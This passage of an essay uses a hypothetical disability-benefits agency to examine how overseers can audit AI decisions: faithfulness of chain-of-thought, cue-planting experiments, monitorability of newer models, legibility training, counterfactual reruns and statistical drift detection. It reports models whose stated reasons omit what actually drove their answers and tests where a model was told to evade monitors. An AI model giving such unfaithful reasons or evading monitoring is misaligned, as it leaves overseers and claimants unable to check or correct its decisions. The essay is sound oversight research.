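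This is a problem for part of the proposal in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025). Caputo suggests applying the methods of administrative law to AI systems, including the duty to give reasons and follow a set process, because courts can check these things even when they cannot judge the decision itself. Part of the reassurance these duties provide with human agencies comes from the work they require, but with AI systems it would have to come almost entirely from checking. Caputo also looks to methods for inspecting a model's internal workings and monitoring its written reasoning, which he thinks could give a fuller guarantee than people get from human agencies. If those methods work well enough, losing the reassurance that comes from effort would matter much less.

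### Who pays when the agent is an AI system

A penalty is useful only if it falls on someone who has something to lose and can change what happens next. At the benefits agency, that rules out the AI system. A fine on the agency comes out of public funds, possibly the same funds that pay the benefits. A fine would matter to the contractor, but the contractor may not know which factors its system used, and it will probably raise its price to cover the risk. The director can lose her job, but if she has no power to change the software, the threat will mainly discourage people from applying for the post.

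In Holmstrom's repairman example, the best contract treats the repairman more leniently when the part that failed was outside his control. By the same logic, the contractor should answer for a factor that its engineers built in, and the official who approved a new version should answer for what the tests showed at the time. This requires a record of who controlled what, made before anything goes wrong, because otherwise each party can plausibly blame another.

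Developers can also build something like a penalty into training by giving lower scores to answers whose reasons a checker finds to be false. The scores change the system's behaviour whether or not it dislikes being penalised. But training can penalise only the falsehoods that the checker catches, so it could produce either a more honest system or one that writes false reasons that pass the check. The developer could not tell which from the scores alone. The quality of the checking therefore matters more than the size of the penalty.

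### When seeing more makes decisions worse

An uninformative reason can waste the overseer's time, and *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows that extra information can also do harm. Prat distinguishes information about what an agent did from information about the consequences. His agent is an expert who wants the principal to think him able, perhaps because she will decide whether to keep him on, a motive economists call a career concern.

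The numbers in Prat's main example fit an examiner at the benefits agency who handles suspicious medical reports. Half of the reports are forgeries, and half of all examiners are able. An able examiner always notices a forgery but judges a genuine report correctly only half the time, no better than a coin toss. A poor examiner is right half the time on either kind of report. Nobody, including the examiner, knows which type she is.

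Suppose the director learns only whether each decision was right, not what the examiner decided. If examiners follow their own judgement, able ones are right three quarters of the time and poor ones half the time, so a decision is right with probability 5/8. A right decision raises the director's estimate that the examiner is able from 1/2 to 3/5, and a wrong one lowers it to 1/3. (Prat prints 2/5 for the last figure, but his numbers give 1/3, which doesn't change the argument.) An examiner who cares about her reputation therefore tries to be right.

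Suppose the director also sees whether the examiner refused or paid. Able examiners never miss a forgery, so anyone who pays on a forged report must be a poor examiner. Refusing a forged report raises the director's estimate to 2/3. On genuine reports, able and poor examiners do equally badly, so neither decision changes her opinion. Since refusing can help an examiner's reputation and cannot hurt it, even an examiner who believes a report is genuine will refuse the claim. If every examiner refuses everything, the director gets the right decision only half the time and learns nothing about who is able.

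This result is compatible with Holmstrom's, though the two seem to conflict, because the principals are in different positions. Holmstrom's principal commits in advance to how she will use the signal. Prat's principal cannot write a lasting contract of that kind. She judges the examiner afterwards on everything she has seen, and the examiner acts with that judgement in mind.

The damage occurs only when one decision is much better evidence of ability than the other. If able examiners wrongly suspected at most a quarter of genuine reports, instead of half, examiners would follow their own judgement even when watched. The director would then gain from watching, because she could identify the able ones more accurately. Prat also finds that only the fear of failure deters conformity, so the more reliably an overseer learns how decisions turned out, the more safely she can look at the decisions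 too.

Prat sees signs of this in existing practice. Sweden has perhaps the strongest freedom of information law, but citizens there have no right to information about a public decision until the government has carried it out. He also cites research finding that American pension funds, whose investors question managers about their strategies, did worse than mutual funds, whose investors mostly look at yearly returns. These examples fit his theory but don't test it.

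Information about consequences can backfire as well. *Costly transparency* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2012) shows that it can push an expert towards whichever answer is most likely to be right, which hurts the principal when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. If 95% of claims of a certain type are unfounded, an examiner who wants a good record will refuse them all and be right 95% of the time, but the 5% of claimants with valid claims may lose their homes. An overseer who counts mistakes without weighing how much harm each does would encourage this.

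### Training for approval

Prat's model concerns actions that an observer can see. Extending it to stated reasons is a reasonable inference, because a reason adds detail about the decision but usually reveals little about how it turned out. An official who must explain herself may choose the decision with the most respectable explanation. At the benefits agency, "insufficient evidence" is easier to defend than "the file was thin but I believed her".

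An AI system has no career, but its training could have a similar effect. Developers commonly train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. Someone rating a decision on a benefit claim sees the decision and the reasons but almost never learns whether the claimant was really disabled, so the ratings will tend to favour what the rater expects a competent official to do. A system trained this way could come to ignore useful but unusual details in a file, as Prat's examiner ignores her own judgement, without wanting anyone to think well of it. Wang found that models revise an estimate when a reviewer objects without new evidence, which is consistent with this explanation, but he did not test where this tendency came from.

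The overseer has an advantage over Prat's principal, who cannot bind herself in advance. A developer can fix the scoring rule before training begins, which puts her closer to Holmstrom's position. She could score the system on consequences and give the raters' impressions little weight. An experiment could train two groups of systems on the same claims. Raters for the first group would see only how each decision turned out, while raters for the second would also see the decision and its reasons. If Prat's mechanism carries over, the second group should make more conventional decisions, and more mistakes when the conventional answer is wrong.

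The consequences of benefits decisions are hard to track because a claimant who gives up after a refusal leaves no record of whether it was a mistake. The agency could get this information by offering an independent medical examination to 100 refused claimants a month, chosen at random. Its overseers could then estimate how many refusals were wrong without relying on the letters. They would still have to read the letters to find out why those refusals were wrong, and this would help only if the stated reasons were the ones that had produced the decisions.

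## Whether an AI system's stated reasons match what drove its decision

Suppose the imaginary benefits agency refuses a claimant who has trouble walking. Her doctor mentioned this in a single line of a report he wrote eight months ago. In its letter, the agency says it refused the claim because the report does not show how far she can walk. That is true and legally relevant, and a tribunal might well uphold the refusal. But the AI system actually refused her because of the hidden rule against reports more than six months old.

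The director reads a few hundred letters like this one, concludes that the agency is too strict about walking distances, and has the contractor make the system accept less detail. The refusals continue because the rule that produces them hasn't changed, and she has spent months loosening a standard that was doing no harm.

Caputo notes that American law requires agencies to give the true reasons for their actions and bars them from inventing justifications afterwards, but that courts examining the substance of a decision often ask whether it is plausible, not whether it is correct. A judge can compare the letter with the file but not with what happened inside the system.

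A reason may accurately describe what drove a decision and still be a bad reason. If the stated reason were "We refused you because your report is eight months old," the tribunal might overturn the refusal, but the director would know exactly what to change.

### Where the reasons come from

The model that decides a claim may write out its reasoning before it answers, called a chain of thought, or write an explanation afterward. Or the agency may give the file and the verdict to a separate system, which drafts the letter explaining the decision. The chain of thought is the most likely of the three to match what drove the decision, because only it is written early enough to affect the outcome. The separate system has only the information the agency gives it, so its letter can give the real grounds only if someone has already recorded them.

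Older software avoids much of this problem. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government AI into five types. The simplest type runs on rules that programmers wrote by hand, so an auditor can trace a decision to a rule. But a person may be unable to follow thousands of intersecting rules, and even a clear rule can have effects that nobody intended. The paper gives the example of a rule that declines benefits to anyone unemployed for more than six months, which may discriminate against women on maternity leave. For systems that learn from data, the available explanation may be only an approximation made after the decision.

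### Planting a cue

Researchers can't directly observe what caused a language model's decision, so they plant a cause and check whether the model's stated reasons include it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a cue and then with one pointing to a wrong answer. One cue, for example, attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor. If a model switched to the cued answer, Young counted the answer as influenced and checked whether the reasoning text acknowledged the cue's influence. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers for which it did.

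In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, whose method Young later followed, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. The unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than the faithful kind.

Young's models, which anyone can download, did better. They acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of 10,276 influenced answers, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. But some of the apparent improvement comes from how it was measured. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment, nearly twice its earlier rate. Young attributes the increase to more explicit cues, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The rates also depend on the judge, which in Young's main analysis was a Claude model. When he used keyword searches and the votes of three other models instead, the overall rate rose to 82.6% and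 Qwen3.5-27B's rate went from 68.3% to 98.9%. Overseers therefore learn little from an agency's claim that its system is "90% faithful" unless they know who measured it and how.

Differences between cues under a single judge are more informative. Models acknowledged a leaked answer key 79.4% of the time and the professor's opinion 53.9%. When the cue was a claim that the model had given that answer in an earlier conversation, the rate fell to 35.5%. Benefits files contain many cues like the last one. If a claimant was refused two years ago and the refusal is still in her file, it could well sway the new decision without appearing in the reasons. Using a larger model would not obviously help, since Young found no strong relationship between size and faithfulness.

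The claimant, in any case, usually sees the letter and not the reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the two texts separately for words connected with the cue:

| Where the words appeared | Share of 10,506 influenced answers |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

In the most extreme case, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the reasoning texts contained such words, but none of the 819 answers did. An auditor who reads only the agency's letters could therefore miss most of what they would find in the reasoning texts.

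These figures probably exaggerate the gap. The search terms included common words such as "source" and "consistent", which may appear by chance in a reasoning text of several thousand words. The prompts also told the models to select an answer, and a short answer has little room for explanation. A system told to explain its refusals might include more of its reasoning in the letter.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises the more basic objection that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the cue. For example, an old refusal in the file might lead the system to look harder at the medical evidence and find a real weakness there. Its stated reasons would be honest but incomplete. If removing the old refusal would have changed the outcome, a director trying to steer the agency needs to know about it.

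The same difficulty affects a more optimistic measure. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a person can follow a model's reasoning and whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models did well on both tests when working on hard problems. But the letter about walking distances might also pass both, because it is easy to follow and a reader could get from the thin report to the refusal without knowing about the six-month rule.

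### Shorter reasoning in a newer model

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with its GPT-6 Astra model, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model is monitorable to the extent that an observer can work out what it did, and why, from the text it produces. Some of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, but the decline also appeared under ordinary conditions.

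In the ordinary tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra did a task and a second model answered a question about what Astra had done. In some tasks the question was whether a planted change had influenced Astra's answer, much as in Young's experiments. The second model saw only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and final answers, or everything. Its score fell if it missed an influence or reported one that wasn't there.

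Seeing the reasoning helped a great deal, as it had with earlier models, but it helped less with Astra at most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the drop to shorter texts that often leave out or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. Some of the texts were empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more.

The gap remained in a set of health questions labelled "Patient Opinion", where the planted change shifted Astra's answers while the reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". Yet on those same questions, Astra's final answers cited the planted change more often than its predecessor's had. A final answer can therefore disclose more about what influenced it than the reasoning behind it does, which is the opposite of the pattern Young found, so an auditor would want to see both.

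OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, with its previous model as the monitor. It also reports that Astra is more likely than its predecessor to respect safety and security limits, so less readable reasoning did not coincide with worse conduct in its tests. But OpenAI attributes the less readable reasoning partly to Astra having less need to write its reasoning down. If that is right, written reasoning will disappear soonest from routine decisions, which include most benefits claims. An agency that upgrades its system to get better decisions could unintentionally lose much of its evidence about them.

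Changes in design could make models' reasoning even harder to read. According to Fortune (2026), several AI safety experts were alarmed that Astra uses looped transformers, a design that runs the same layers of the network repeatedly. They were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people can't read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

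### The price of answers that people can check

Developers can also train models to write answers that a reader can easily check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with school-level maths problems. They use "legibility" to mean how easily a reader can check a solution, which is narrower than the legibility of an institution.

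Researchers first rewarded a model only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

The team then trained two models against each other. A small "verifier" learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger "prover" earned rewards in one role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in another for incorrect solutions that fooled it. Over several rounds the verifier became harder to fool. The solutions from the first role ended up about as easy for people to check as the original model's, and many more of them were correct.

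However, the prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026) put their accuracies at roughly 60% and 80% in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Kirchner's team called this loss a legibility tax. At a benefits agency, a loss of that size would mean thousands more wrong decisions a month in exchange for clearer letters, and no director should accept that.

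Kim and Lee avoid nearly all of the loss in accuracy by having one model solve the problem and a second, the "translator", rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translated solutions 56.9%, while a single model trained in roughly Kirchner's way got 22.3%. The comparison may overstate the new method's advantage, because the single model could not reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee also used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

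The larger problem for steering is that the translator need not preserve the solver's reasons. Kim and Lee call it faithful when it keeps the solver's final answer, which it did 99.8% of the time. Kirchner and colleagues say explicitly that their definition of legibility ignores how the model reasoned. This hardly matters in maths, because a valid proof establishes the answer however the solver found it. It does matter when a claim is refused. A translator could justify the six-month refusal with an orderly argument about walking distances, and every step might be correct even if the solver refused for other reasons. The director would learn that the refusal was defensible, but not what would change it, which is what she wanted to know.

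### Changing the fact and running the claim again

Nobody measures human officials in this way, so this evidence doesn't show that AI systems are worse. Software can decide a claim again with one fact changed and no memory of its first decision, which an official cannot do. Caputo points out that algorithms are often, though not always, easier to explain and correct than people.

The refused claim shows how a simple version would work. The letter implies a prediction: if the report had shown how far the claimant can walk, the agency would have paid. An auditor can test that. She makes copies of the file, changes one fact in each, and runs every copy 100 times, because the same system may answer differently on different runs. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

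| Version of the file | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| As the claimant sent it | 96 |
| With a full account of how far she can walk | 94 |
| With the report dated two months ago | 11 |
| With both changes | 8 |

Supplying the evidence requested in the letter changes the number of refusals by only two in 100, which could easily be chance. Changing the date turns nearly every refusal into a payment. The auditor has therefore established that the stated reason is unfaithful, without reading or trusting the system's reasoning.

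Testing could make audits much more effective. If it let the auditor recognise every false reason among the 30 refusals she reads each month, instead of half, her monthly chance of catching the six-month rule would rise from about 40% to about 64%. At 400 runs a claim, she would need 12,000 runs a month. That is more than the agency's own 10,000 decisions, but it would probably still cost less than a team of human examiners.

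But the auditor has to think of changing the date, and nothing in the letter suggests it. Young knew where to look because he had planted the cue. She could change one fact at a time, but that fails when two grounds are each sufficient. If the system would refuse the claim for its thin evidence alone and also for its old report alone, changing either one leaves the refusal in place, and a faithful reason looks false. She would have to change both to see that the refusal depends on them, and a file with 40 facts has 780 pairs to test.

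Altered files can also mislead the auditor. If the auditor changes the report's date but not the date of the appointment it describes, the system may react to the contradiction rather than to the new date. The date may also stand in for something else, such as a region where doctors are slow to write reports, so finding a fact that changes the decision doesn't always explain why it does.

Finally, the auditor needs the version of the system that made the decision, with the same instructions and data. If the contractor replaced it last month, testing the new version can't show for certain what drove the earlier refusal. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" recording each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. The auditor could then identify the version she needs, but someone would still have to keep it in working order. An agency that keeps old versions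 working can also re-decide old cases to see whether its standards have changed.

A required reason is more useful when an auditor can test it. "Insufficient evidence" is almost impossible to test, because the agency can always answer that the added evidence was still not enough. A test can contradict a more specific reason, such as "The report does not show how far you can walk."

### When one author chooses the rule and another writes the reasons

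Testing of this kind works when software made the decision. It is much less useful when people choose a policy and software writes the justification, which has become a concern in the United States. In July, Newhouse (2026) reported in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* mounting concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend as the Trump administration pursued deregulation.

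Agency heads have long chosen policies and left staff to write the preamble, the published text that explains a rule. But a human drafter has to find out why her superiors want the rule. If the evidence is against the rule, she may tell them, and sometimes they change it. An AI system can draft the preamble from the policy and the evidence alone. It may flag a weak argument if someone asks, but no one has to ask, and the people who chose the rule no longer have to discuss it with the people who must defend it.

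Suppose the director of the benefits agency openly adopts the six-month rule to save money. A drafting system then uses the medical literature to write a preamble justifying the rule on the grounds that recent reports are more accurate. Two years later, an evaluation finds that older reports are just as accurate. If accuracy had been her reason, the director would now drop the rule. Instead, she orders a new preamble, perhaps about fraud, and has it the same afternoon. Legislators who spent those two years disputing the medical evidence were contesting a reason the system had produced, rather than the one that led the director to adopt the rule.

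Rerunning the drafting system with different evidence would show whether the preamble changes, but not whether the director would have chosen differently. An overseer could learn more by giving the system the same evidence, telling it that the agency had decided against the six-month rule, and asking for a preamble defending that choice. If the result is just as persuasive, the published preamble reveals almost nothing about why the agency chose as it did. The evidence may have been balanced. In that case the legislature needs to know what value judgement settled the matter, such as how many wrongful refusals the director was willing to accept for each million dollars saved, and only the director can supply that.

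In the reverse case, an AI system recommends the rule and officials write the reasons. The officials may sincerely describe why the recommendation convinced them without knowing what produced it, but the overseer can at least rerun the recommendation with different evidence. When a person made the choice, AI tools may help the overseer search the record, but they can't recover a motive that nobody wrote down. She can still compare the new preamble with the old one and notice that the justification for the same rule has changed.

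## How a series of reasons can show drift

An overseer who compares preambles for the same rule, or letters to claimants, can learn something that no single document contains. A refusal for thin medical evidence reads the same whether the agency has always refused such claims or began to last spring. Even an auditor who reruns the claim and confirms that the stated reason drove the decision doesn't learn whether the agency would have paid the claim a year ago, or whether the legislature would want it to pay now.

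She can learn this from a long series of decisions and reasons, but what she should look for depends on how the agency and its principals came to differ.

### Four kinds of drift

In the most familiar kind of drift, the agent departs from its mandate. Suppose the law requires reasonable medical evidence, and a family doctor's note used to be enough. After several software updates, the imaginary agency's AI systems start requiring a specialist's report. Neither the law nor the claimants have changed, and nobody ordered the new requirement.

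An agency can also go wrong by staying the same while the world changes. Caputo's example is a model trained on pre-pandemic disability claims, which may do badly on claims involving long COVID. He adds that people may change their behaviour in response to an AI system. For instance, claimants' advisers might learn which phrases get a claim paid, and doctors might start putting them in every report. The phrases would then be a worse guide to who is disabled, but the systems would give them the same weight as before.

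Sometimes the principals' wishes change. If voters elect a legislature that worries more about delay than about wrongful payments, an agency that keeps asking for second reports is no longer doing what the legislature wants. An auditor looking for a change in the agency's reasons would find none. Whether the agency is at fault depends on whether anyone told it. If the legislature never amended the law, the agency is arguably right to carry on, but its actions still differ from what its principals want.

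Finally, a measure can slowly replace the aim it stood for. The agency can count wrongful payments more easily than failures to pay eligible people, because each payment it recovers has a dollar value, while an eligible person who gives up often leaves no record. If the contractor adjusts the systems every quarter to recover more money, their decisions will tend to favor recovery. A few years later, the agency may describe recovering money as its purpose in its annual report.

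Each kind of drift requires a different comparison. To find out whether the systems have departed from their mandate, an auditor can hold the claims fixed and see whether the decisions change. If she suspects that the world has changed, she needs to know how the agency's decisions turn out for new claimants. To check whether the principals' wishes have changed, she has to compare the agency's stated aims with what the legislature wants now. To see whether a measure has replaced an aim, she needs the original aims and evidence about what the measure leaves out.

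### What a reason commits its giver to

Reasons are worth adding to an overseer's count of payments and refusals because a reason applies to more than one case. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer made this argument about reasons in a 1995 article, *Giving Reasons*, and restated it in his book *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009). A man who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he will carry one whenever rain is forecast. A doctor who prescribes a statin because a patient has high cholesterol has given a reason to prescribe it to other patients with high cholesterol, though other reasons may outweigh it.

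Someone who gives a reason is therefore presumptively committed to it in later cases. In another of Schauer's examples, he tells a friend that he gives money to Oxfam because it helps to feed starving children in Africa. The friend then asks him to give to another charity that does the same. He may have grounds to refuse, such as a difference between the charities or a lack of money, but he owes the friend an explanation if he does. Schauer compares this to promising, because other people reasonably rely on what the speaker has said.

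Not every explanation creates such a commitment. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) distinguishes an explanation, which identifies the factors that led to a decision, from a justification, which also shows why the decision was right. "The age of the report counted most in this case" explains a refusal but leaves the agency free to weigh the next report differently. "A report more than six months old cannot establish a claimant's present condition" is a rule, and an auditor can check whether the agency follows it the next time it receives a seven-month-old report.

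Courts sometimes abandon their reasons without saying so. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court ruled against enforcing racially discriminatory property covenants, reasoning that private discrimination becomes the state's action when the state enforces it. Taken literally, that reason would also have covered racist conditions in wills and the use of trespass law against sit-in protesters. According to Schauer, the Court was unwilling to go that far and "studiously avoided mentioning" *Shelley* in later such cases. Someone reading only one of the later opinions might not have noticed anything odd, but someone reading them in order, starting with *Shelley*, would have seen that the Court had stopped giving that reason.

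Schauer also explains why institutions avoid broad reasons. A court that gives one restricts itself in future cases whose facts it can't foresee, so it may prefer to say no more than the case requires. The benefits agency has the same motive. If it refuses a claim "on the evidence in this file", it commits itself to almost nothing, so an auditor has little to compare with its later decisions.

It is less clear whether giving a reason holds anyone to it. Stack points out that Stiglitz's experiments did not test whether people later stuck to their reasons. He suggests testing that, and whether the public thinks better of agencies whose decisions stay consistent with their earlier reasons.

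There is even less cause to assume that an AI system will follow its earlier reasons. A language model that decides a claim in June usually doesn't have access to the letter it wrote in January unless the agency supplies it. Researchers could test whether earlier reasons constrain the system by giving them to one copy and not another, then counting how often each departs from them. An agency that sticks to its old reasons drifts less, but even if it doesn't, the auditor can use them as a standard to find the departures.

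An auditor will find drift most easily when two decisions contradict each other. Drift is harder to find when an agency keeps the same wording but applies it to more and more cases. In January it might use "insufficient medical evidence" to refuse a claim with no report, in June a claim with a one-line report, and in December a claim with a full page. Each refusal resembles the ones just before it, so the agency can defend every step by pointing to a recent decision. To see the change, the auditor has to count how often the agency gives that reason over time.

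### Why last month is the wrong comparison

Suppose that one January the agency decides 10,000 claims and refuses roughly 3,000, including 800 (8.0% of all claims) for insufficient medical evidence. That share then rises by 0.2 percentage points a month until it reaches 10.4%, or 1,040 claims, the following January. Someone who reads one of those 1,040 refusal letters can't tell whether it is among the 800 that the agency would have sent anyway or the 240 extra.

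Reading a modest sample doesn't help much either. A reviewer who reads 200 files from each January should expect 16 of these refusals in the first and about 21 in the second. But each count will typically be off by about four through chance alone, and more than one time in five the second sample will contain no more of these refusals than the first. To tell the two months apart with reasonable confidence, she would need to read about 2,600 files from each. At ten minutes a file, that would take more than 430 hours for each month.

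Counting every decision is far more powerful, provided the auditor makes the right comparison. The standard error of a difference is roughly the gap that chance alone would typically produce. For two months with 10,000 claims each and a refusal rate near 8%, it is √(2 × 0.08 × 0.92 / 10,000), or about 0.38 percentage points. The monthly rise of 0.2 points is only about half a standard error, and by a common rule of thumb, a difference of less than two standard errors could easily be noise.

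| Comparison | Rise (percentage points) | Standard error | Rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| February with the first January | 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.5 |
| May with the first January | 0.8 | 0.39 | 2.0 |
| July with the first January | 1.2 | 0.40 | 3.0 |
| Second January with December | 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| Second January with the first January | 2.4 | 0.41 | 5.9 |

An official who compares each month only with the last would accept earlier drift as normal and would probably see nothing unusual all year. In about three months out of ten, the refusal rate would fall, because random variation would outweigh the trend. If she investigated every monthly change larger than two standard errors, she would investigate in about 7% of months if the agency was drifting and about 5% if it was steady.

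An auditor who keeps the first January as the baseline for every month needs no extra data. She would probably suspect drift by May, be fairly confident of it by July and have almost no doubt by the following January.

If the contractor instead installed the hidden six-month rule overnight, and it raised these refusals by one percentage point, the rise would be about 2.5 standard errors in the first month, so the official might notice it then. If she missed it, her monthly comparisons would return to normal while the rule was still operating, but she could still see the rise by comparing against the fixed baseline.

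These figures assume that claims are independent of one another, but a single event, such as a factory closing or a large clinic changing its standard form, can affect many claims at once. If months ordinarily varied twice as much as the calculation assumes, the year's rise would be about three standard errors instead of six. The agency can estimate that variation from its past records, and comparing one January with the next removes most seasonal effects.

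The auditor also has to limit false alarms. If she tracks 20 grounds for refusal and investigates every change of more than two standard errors, chance will give her about one false alarm a month. Waiting for three standard errors reduces this to about one every 18 months, but she will find real drift later.

The choice of baseline matters too. If the agency was already too strict in the first January, that strictness will become the standard for later comparisons. And if the agency starts a new baseline with every new version of the software, it will repeat the official's mistake, only more slowly.

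### Deciding old claims again

A rise of 2.4 points is good evidence that something has changed, but it doesn't show what. The systems may have become stricter, or busy doctors may have started writing shorter reports. The agency can distinguish between these explanations by deciding old claims again.

Suppose an auditor takes 1,000 archived claims from the first January, 80 of which the agency refused for insufficient evidence, and gives them to the current system. If it refuses 104 of them on that ground, the system has become stricter, because the claims are the same. If it refuses 80 again, the auditor should look at how the claims now arriving differ from the archived ones.

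Because both versions of the system judged the same 1,000 claims, the auditor can look only at the ones whose outcome changed. Suppose the current system newly refuses 44 claims on this ground and no longer refuses 20 others, which gives the 24 extra refusals. If the system were merely inconsistent, changes in the two directions should be about equally common. A surplus of 24 among 64 changes is three standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. The same gap between two separate samples of 1,000 claims would be less than two standard errors. The auditor can also run the old version twice on the same claims to see how inconsistent the system normally is.

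If the agency has kept the old version, she can give it the new claims as well. The two tests together distinguish more possibilities than either does alone:

| What has changed | Current system, old claims | Old system, current claims |
|---|---|---|
| Only the system | 10.4% refused | 8.0% refused |
| Only the caseload | 8.0% | 10.4% |
| Both, about equally | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| The system has become stricter only about a kind of claim that is new | 8.0% | 8.0% |

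An auditor who runs only the first test can misread the last row. Suppose an update made the system harsh towards long COVID claims, and the archive contains none. The current system would refuse the same 80 archived claims as before, and she would wrongly attribute the change to the caseload.

Even when the caseload really is the cause, the agency may be drifting from what the legislature asked for. If doctors now write shorter reports about equally disabled people, a system that keeps applying its old standard will refuse more people who should be paid.

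In the test, the system must also decide each claim as if it were still the original date. Otherwise, a report that was two months old in the first January would be 14 months old a year later, and a system with the six-month rule would refuse many claims it had once paid. The auditor should remove the original decision from the file, since Young found in experiments that models could follow an answer attributed to them earlier without acknowledging it. She should also keep the test claims away from the contractor, because a system trained on them might reproduce the old answers while applying a new standard to everyone else.

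### The records an auditor needs

These comparisons are possible only if the agency keeps suitable records from the start. For every refusal, it should record the ground as a code from a fixed list, along with a few facts such as the type and date of the medical report. A code can be useful even when it conceals the true reason. If the systems record refusals under the six-month rule as "insufficient evidence", a jump in the use of that code won't reveal the rule, but it will show the auditor roughly which period to examine.

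The agency also needs a dated statement of its aims that is specific enough to compare with later statements. "Pay eligible people promptly" would be hard for an auditor to compare, but "Decide nine claims in ten within 30 days, and wrongly refuse no more than one eligible person in 50" would let her see whether the agency later relaxed either target or stopped mentioning it.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, recommends something similar for a different purpose. He asks whether the public accepts an AI system's authority as rightful, which accuracy alone does not guarantee. He proposes public rulebooks, stable change logs and statements of reasons that ordinary people can follow. Where it isn't feasible to explain every decision, he suggests publishing stable principles that state what the system is trying to do and what it will not do. If outsiders keep dated copies of these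 documents, the agency can't easily revise its aims without anyone noticing.

Caputo's Model and System Dossier would include a change log recording whether anyone had retrained the model, changed its data sources or altered how the agency prepares its inputs and handles its outputs, and why. An auditor who sees refusals begin to rise in March could then check what changed in February. The Dossier would also record who can authorise changes, which helps distinguish drift from policy. If the director openly ordered the rise in refusals, it is policy, and the legislature can take it up with her.

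The Dossier would also include a monitoring plan that specifies how the agency will detect drift, what thresholds will trigger a review and how it will adjust or retrain the system. The agency should choose those thresholds before it sees the figures, because otherwise it can always pick ones it has not crossed. Caputo would make the Dossier part of the official record, so that people challenging a decision in court could argue that the monitoring was inadequate. He would require much more documentation for a system that recommends refusing disability benefits than for one that sorts incoming mail. He argues that regular monitoring is cheaper and less harmful than waiting for someone the system has hurt to sue.

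Caputo also proposes requiring fresh procedure when an agency makes a material change to a model. Following full public procedure for every small adjustment would halt AI use. But an update can change how an agency treats people as much as a new rule would, and without this requirement the agency could avoid the procedure for changing rules by changing its software instead.

Caputo lists four factors for judging whether an update is material. One is its effect on outcomes, such as the share of disability claims the agency approves. Another is its effect on reasoning. A system that relied on work history might rely on medical evidence after retraining, so claimants would need to present their cases differently even if the approval rate stayed the same. To detect this, he suggests running the same test cases before and after retraining and comparing the model's internal activity. The other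 two factors are whether the update affects groups differently and whether it changes the system's basic design.

After a material change, the agency would have to update the Dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects. Caputo intends this to be less demanding than the full rulemaking procedure, in which the public can comment on a draft. But he argues that if the update changes the standard the agency actually applies, the agency has in effect amended its rule and should follow the existing procedure for amendments.

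The trigger can miss gradual drift because Caputo frames each factor as a question about a single update. Suppose the agency treats a change of more than one percentage point in refusals as material, and the contractor updates the system every month. Each of the twelve updates in the example adds only 0.2 points, so none would qualify, but together they add 2.4. The agency could avoid this by comparing each version with the last one that went through the procedure. The trigger would then operate twice in the year, in July and the following January, which would not slow the agency much. The trigger would still miss cases in which the world changes and nobody updates the system, so the agency would have to rely on its monitoring plan for those.

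### What the categories leave out

Scott's history of the state gives reason to be wary of this counting. A list of refusal codes simplifies claims much as German foresters reduced the forest to timber. It lets an overseer follow the agency's decisions from a distance, but the overseer may overlook whatever has no code, and the agency may start to manage the codes instead of the claims.

The benefits agency could become much harsher without changing its refusal rate. If the systems kept asking for one more medical report, some claimants would give up, and their claims would have no refusal code because the agency had not refused them. New kinds of illness would also be hard to see. Until someone added a code for long COVID, the systems would have to file refusals of long COVID claims under the closest existing code.

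Caputo has a related worry that, when AI helps people comment on proposed rules, a structured form might force their concerns into "pre-approved categories that miss nuance". He would therefore keep the option of writing freely. The benefits agency could likewise keep the full text of every letter alongside its code. Once a year, people who had not seen the list of codes could sort a random sample of letters into groups of their own. If they kept finding a group that the list lacked, the agency should add it.

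Changing the list would once have ruined the series, because recoding years of old letters by hand cost too much. An AI system can now recode them cheaply, but the agency would have to use the same version of the system for the whole archive and have people check a sample. Otherwise, a change in how the system sorts letters could look like a change in how the agency treats claimants.

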